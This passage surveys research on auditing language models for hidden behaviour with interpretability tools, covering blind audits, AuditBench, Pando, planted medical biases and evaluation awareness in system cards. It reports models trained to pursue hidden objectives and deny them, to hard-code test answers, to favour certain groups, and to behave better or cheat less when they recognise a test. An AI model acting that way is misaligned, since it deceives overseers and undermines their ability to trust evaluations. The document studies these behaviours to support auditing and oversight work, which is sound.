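A person can inspect thirty word clouds, but a standard BERT network has 768 features before its final layer, and a single feature may respond to both useful and harmful patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also got less promising results with another type of network, perhaps because the word clouds did not represent its features accurately.

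### Testing the diagnosis after a gain

An improvement on shifted data does not show that the explanation identified the right fault. The penalty may have prevented a bad training run even if the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnosis may also be right, but the repaired model may still use the shortcut and have improved for another reason.

The input edits that confirm a shortcut can also show whether a repair has removed it. For the posts about religion, the engineer would swap each suspect name for an uncommon one and count how many predictions change, once before the repair and once after. If the count falls from 20 in 100 to 2 in 100, the repair has removed most of the reliance on names. If it stays at 20, the better score on the web pages has another cause.

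Even a large fall would not prove that the names had caused the poor results on the web pages. To test this, the engineer needs to compare the repair with an equally strong one aimed at the wrong target, such as disabling 14 features at random. Each needs several runs, because a single lucky run can produce a gain as large as those in most of these studies.

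## Checking language models for hidden behaviour with internal tools

The text classifiers in the film-review experiments had one task each, and their faults could usually be traced to particular words. Developers of large language models have to look for faulty behaviours, such as flattering every user, or praising one company's researchers while judging everyone else's work normally. Such a behaviour doesn't correspond to any column or image region, and it may appear only in conversations that nobody thought to test.

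A developer can ask a language model why it behaves as it does. Its answers may be correct, but the model may be unable to report the causes, or may have learned to deny them. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year's worth of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. The results were messy, and factors other than self-knowledge explained much of the apparent success. Internal tools are attractive because they could supply evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself.

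### Four tools that work on activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network computes a list of activations for each token. The tests repeatedly use four tools to read or change these activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, drawn from a set that can contain millions. Many of the features in this set respond to a recognisable topic. Because there can be so many, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses another language model to write a description of each one.

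The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the network's final step to it, skipping the layers in between. This produces a list of tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that middle layer.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes its reply. For example, researchers can make an "honesty" vector by subtracting the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one.

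An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary language. *LatentQA* introduced a similar decoder, trained on activations paired with questions and answers.

### A blind audit by four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test of such tools in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse. They also trained it not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

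The three teams that could inspect the model's activations and search its training data all found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. So people can find a hidden objective that nobody has described to them, which the studies of saliency maps and unknown shortcuts had not shown.

The audit does not show how much the internal tools contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the hidden behaviour. The audit covered only one model. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

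The same people also can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. The EvalXRL proposal would do much the same for repairs.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then gave copies of each kind either lighter or stronger training in not admitting the behaviour. All 56 displayed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

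The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each setting had 896 runs, 16 per model.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. One sets the first words of its reply, another makes it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue raw text outside any conversation. In the improved versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the tool returns all the results.

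| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a simple black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

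The simple black-box tools added nothing, so the benefit came from trying many varied inputs. The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had made the target model. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training not to admit it | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
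| Conversations | Lighter | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The 46.9% includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat alone on that group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Each group contains only 14 models, so a single model can change the average considerably. One model in the easiest group expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentioned specific legislation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. That model alone raised the oracles' average for the group by 5.8 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may be too favourable. Two of the improved black-box tools found the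 behaviour in 15 runs.

Text completion, the best black-box tool, had an advantage that a developer may not have. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group and in 82.6% on the models that learned from documents and had the stronger training. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues raw text, but a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training would probably have left no such documents. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

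The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was also uneven, because the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools returned readings for 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the helper model could write new inputs in response to a hint from the investigator. Generic prompts may reveal little about a behaviour that occurs only in a particular situation. For example, none of the white-box tools helped the investigator find that some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. But when the improved user-message tool made the models write the user's part, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

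AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The investigator also has to make ten guesses every time, so it would report ten faults even in a sound model.

### Why useful evidence did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also assessed the tools' outputs separately from the investigation. In one test, they told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and had it judge whether each output pointed to it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers give three reasons why this happened.

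The investigator often used a tool poorly or not at all. It did not try the simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could force the opening of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the benefit of the helper model, which produced varied inputs without the investigator having to think of them.

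Noisy output also distracted the investigator. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the investigator spent its effort on these false leads. The summaries of automated test conversations had a similar effect. With them, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. As a result, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

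In other cases the investigator saw relevant evidence but failed to infer the right hypothesis from it. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder returned relevant features, about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The data scientists who saw the jump in income at age 38 and found a reason to accept it made a similar mistake.

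A more capable investigator model might avoid some of these errors. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper software to matter less as agents improve, but their main results come from only one investigator model.

### Separating the tool's contribution from the model's answers

An investigator that can both use a white-box tool and chat with the model may succeed because of the chat rather than the tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents 720 small models built to control for it. Each is a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that answers yes or no according to a planted decision tree, which uses between one and four of the input's ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and a rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk.

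A third of the models also learned to state the true reason for each decision, and another third learned to give a false reason based on fields that the rule ignores. The rest were not trained to give reasons. An AI agent then saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. The agent also received at most one of the following for the same ten inputs: the model's stated reasons or the output of an internal tool.

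Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what an internal tool can add for an ideal predictor:

$$0\le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here Acc* is the best achievable accuracy, *D* the ten examples, *V* the model's stated reasons and *W* the tool's output. *I* measures how much *W* reveals about the answer *Y* to a new input *X* beyond what *D* and *V* reveal. If *I* is 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 5 percentage points to accuracy. If the stated reasons give the whole rule, it can add nothing. This extends Guo and colleagues' point about explanations computed from inputs and predictions. An internal tool can help even an ideal reasoner, but only with information that the examples and the model's stated reasons lack.

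The table gives the average accuracy on the 90 new inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the output.

| Information besides the ten examples | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
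| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Input gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The middle column shows why the baseline matters. Relevance patching did better than the examples alone, adding 6.4 points, but worse than the model's stated reasons, which added 8.8. When the reasons were absent or false, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any column.

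Even the gradient methods' advantage depends partly on how well the agent used the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the examples and took a majority vote among them. It used neither a language model nor any internal information, and scored 77.1% on the models without trained reasons and 78.5% on those with false ones, almost equal to the 78.7% for relevance patching. The program was built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not have.

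Relevance patching was better at identifying which fields mattered. For rules with four fields and no trained reasons, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0% with the examples alone to 56.7%, but raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing the fields is not enough to reconstruct all 15 tests in a four-field tree. For someone checking whether a model uses a shortcut, the field names may be the more useful result.

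To explain the differences between the tools, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that several of them gave to five fields in 80 car-buying models. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field belonged to the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly detected that the prompt contained a field such as colour, which anyone could see by reading the prompt. The gradient methods measured how much each field affected the decision. Sparse autoencoder features selected by their gradients depended little on the field's identity but did not reflect the rule either.

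Relevance patching may be hard to improve on with current tools. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours. The agent found no new kind of useful signal, and its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

These rules are simple and the models are small, so Zhong and colleagues see the weak results as a warning about harder audits. But the setup favoured gradients, because each input was divided into named fields and the output was a single yes or no. A developer who suspects that a model has a subtle political bias doesn't have a list of fields like this to score.

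### Biases in medical models

Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways, which may affect how well the tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to give reasons. On a test of general conversation, they scored about 86% as high as the original Gemma model. Some gave no reason when prompted for one, which weakens the black-box comparison.

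Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help recover its rule. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because of the original training, although the evidence is only a correlation.

For a more realistic test, they used multiple-choice medical questions to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than the one in AuditBench. Some of the resulting models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, others to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients. The training also included versions of the questions without the relevant patient detail, which the models were meant to answer normally. This produced 163 models whose bias was strong enough to audit.

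An AI auditor received ten examples showing the bias, then questioned the model and could request readings from an internal tool. The tools were honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that accounts for the average effect of the layers it skips. A separate model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The racial bias was easiest to find and the age bias hardest. All three internal tools helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the score for age by 0.21, so a tool's benefit on one bias was a poor guide to its benefit on another. Ordinary questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so a developer could often have found the bias by reading that reasoning.

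The models' general quality did not consistently predict the tools' success either. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical knowledge had more words related to the bias in their Jacobian lens readings (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that were better at conversation had fewer (−0.40). A developer therefore cannot assume that a tool that gives a clear reading on a deliberately altered model will give an equally clear one on the model awaiting release. All the audited models were biased, so the study could not measure how often the tools raise false alarms.

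### What developers have found before release

Developers publish safety findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards include results from internal tools, and the most consistent finding concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, good test results are misleading. Held-out accuracy is misleading in a similar way when the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

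A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its replies is not enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a tool for such cases and used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, the description can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

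The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. A description can contain false details even when the reconstruction is good, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also report that agents with this tool outperformed the comparison agents in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. This removes one of the uncertainties in the four-team audit.

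To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, then repeated tests of misaligned behaviour, deception and biology knowledge. In the later Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made the model's behaviour slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, it increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. These results are more informative than a description of an activation because they measure a change in behaviour. However, steering can disturb a model in other ways, so such an experiment needs a control that adds an unrelated vector of equal strength.

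The Mythos Preview audit estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and gradients to pick out the features that affected the output. In Pando, a similar combination gave no reliable benefit. The two uses are quite different, since Pando's agents had to infer a precise rule in a small model, while Anthropic's researchers were interpreting particular actions of a large one. Even so, the feature labels alone are not strong evidence of why a model acted as it did.

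For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an investigator with internal tools to review each transcript from its automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the awareness to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different measure, so it is not comparable with these figures.

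cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This matters for interpreting the other test results. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts and recognises a test in 43% of them. If recognition makes no difference, the rate in real use might also be about 1%. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, all the failures come from the other 57%, where the rate is 1.75%. The effect could also run the other way if the model takes more risks because it thinks the situation is not real.

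In a simple black-box experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers one artificial task. Telling a model that it is being tested may also have a different effect from letting it work this out.

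Internal findings are only part of the evidence behind a release decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The next month, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The assessment remained "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.
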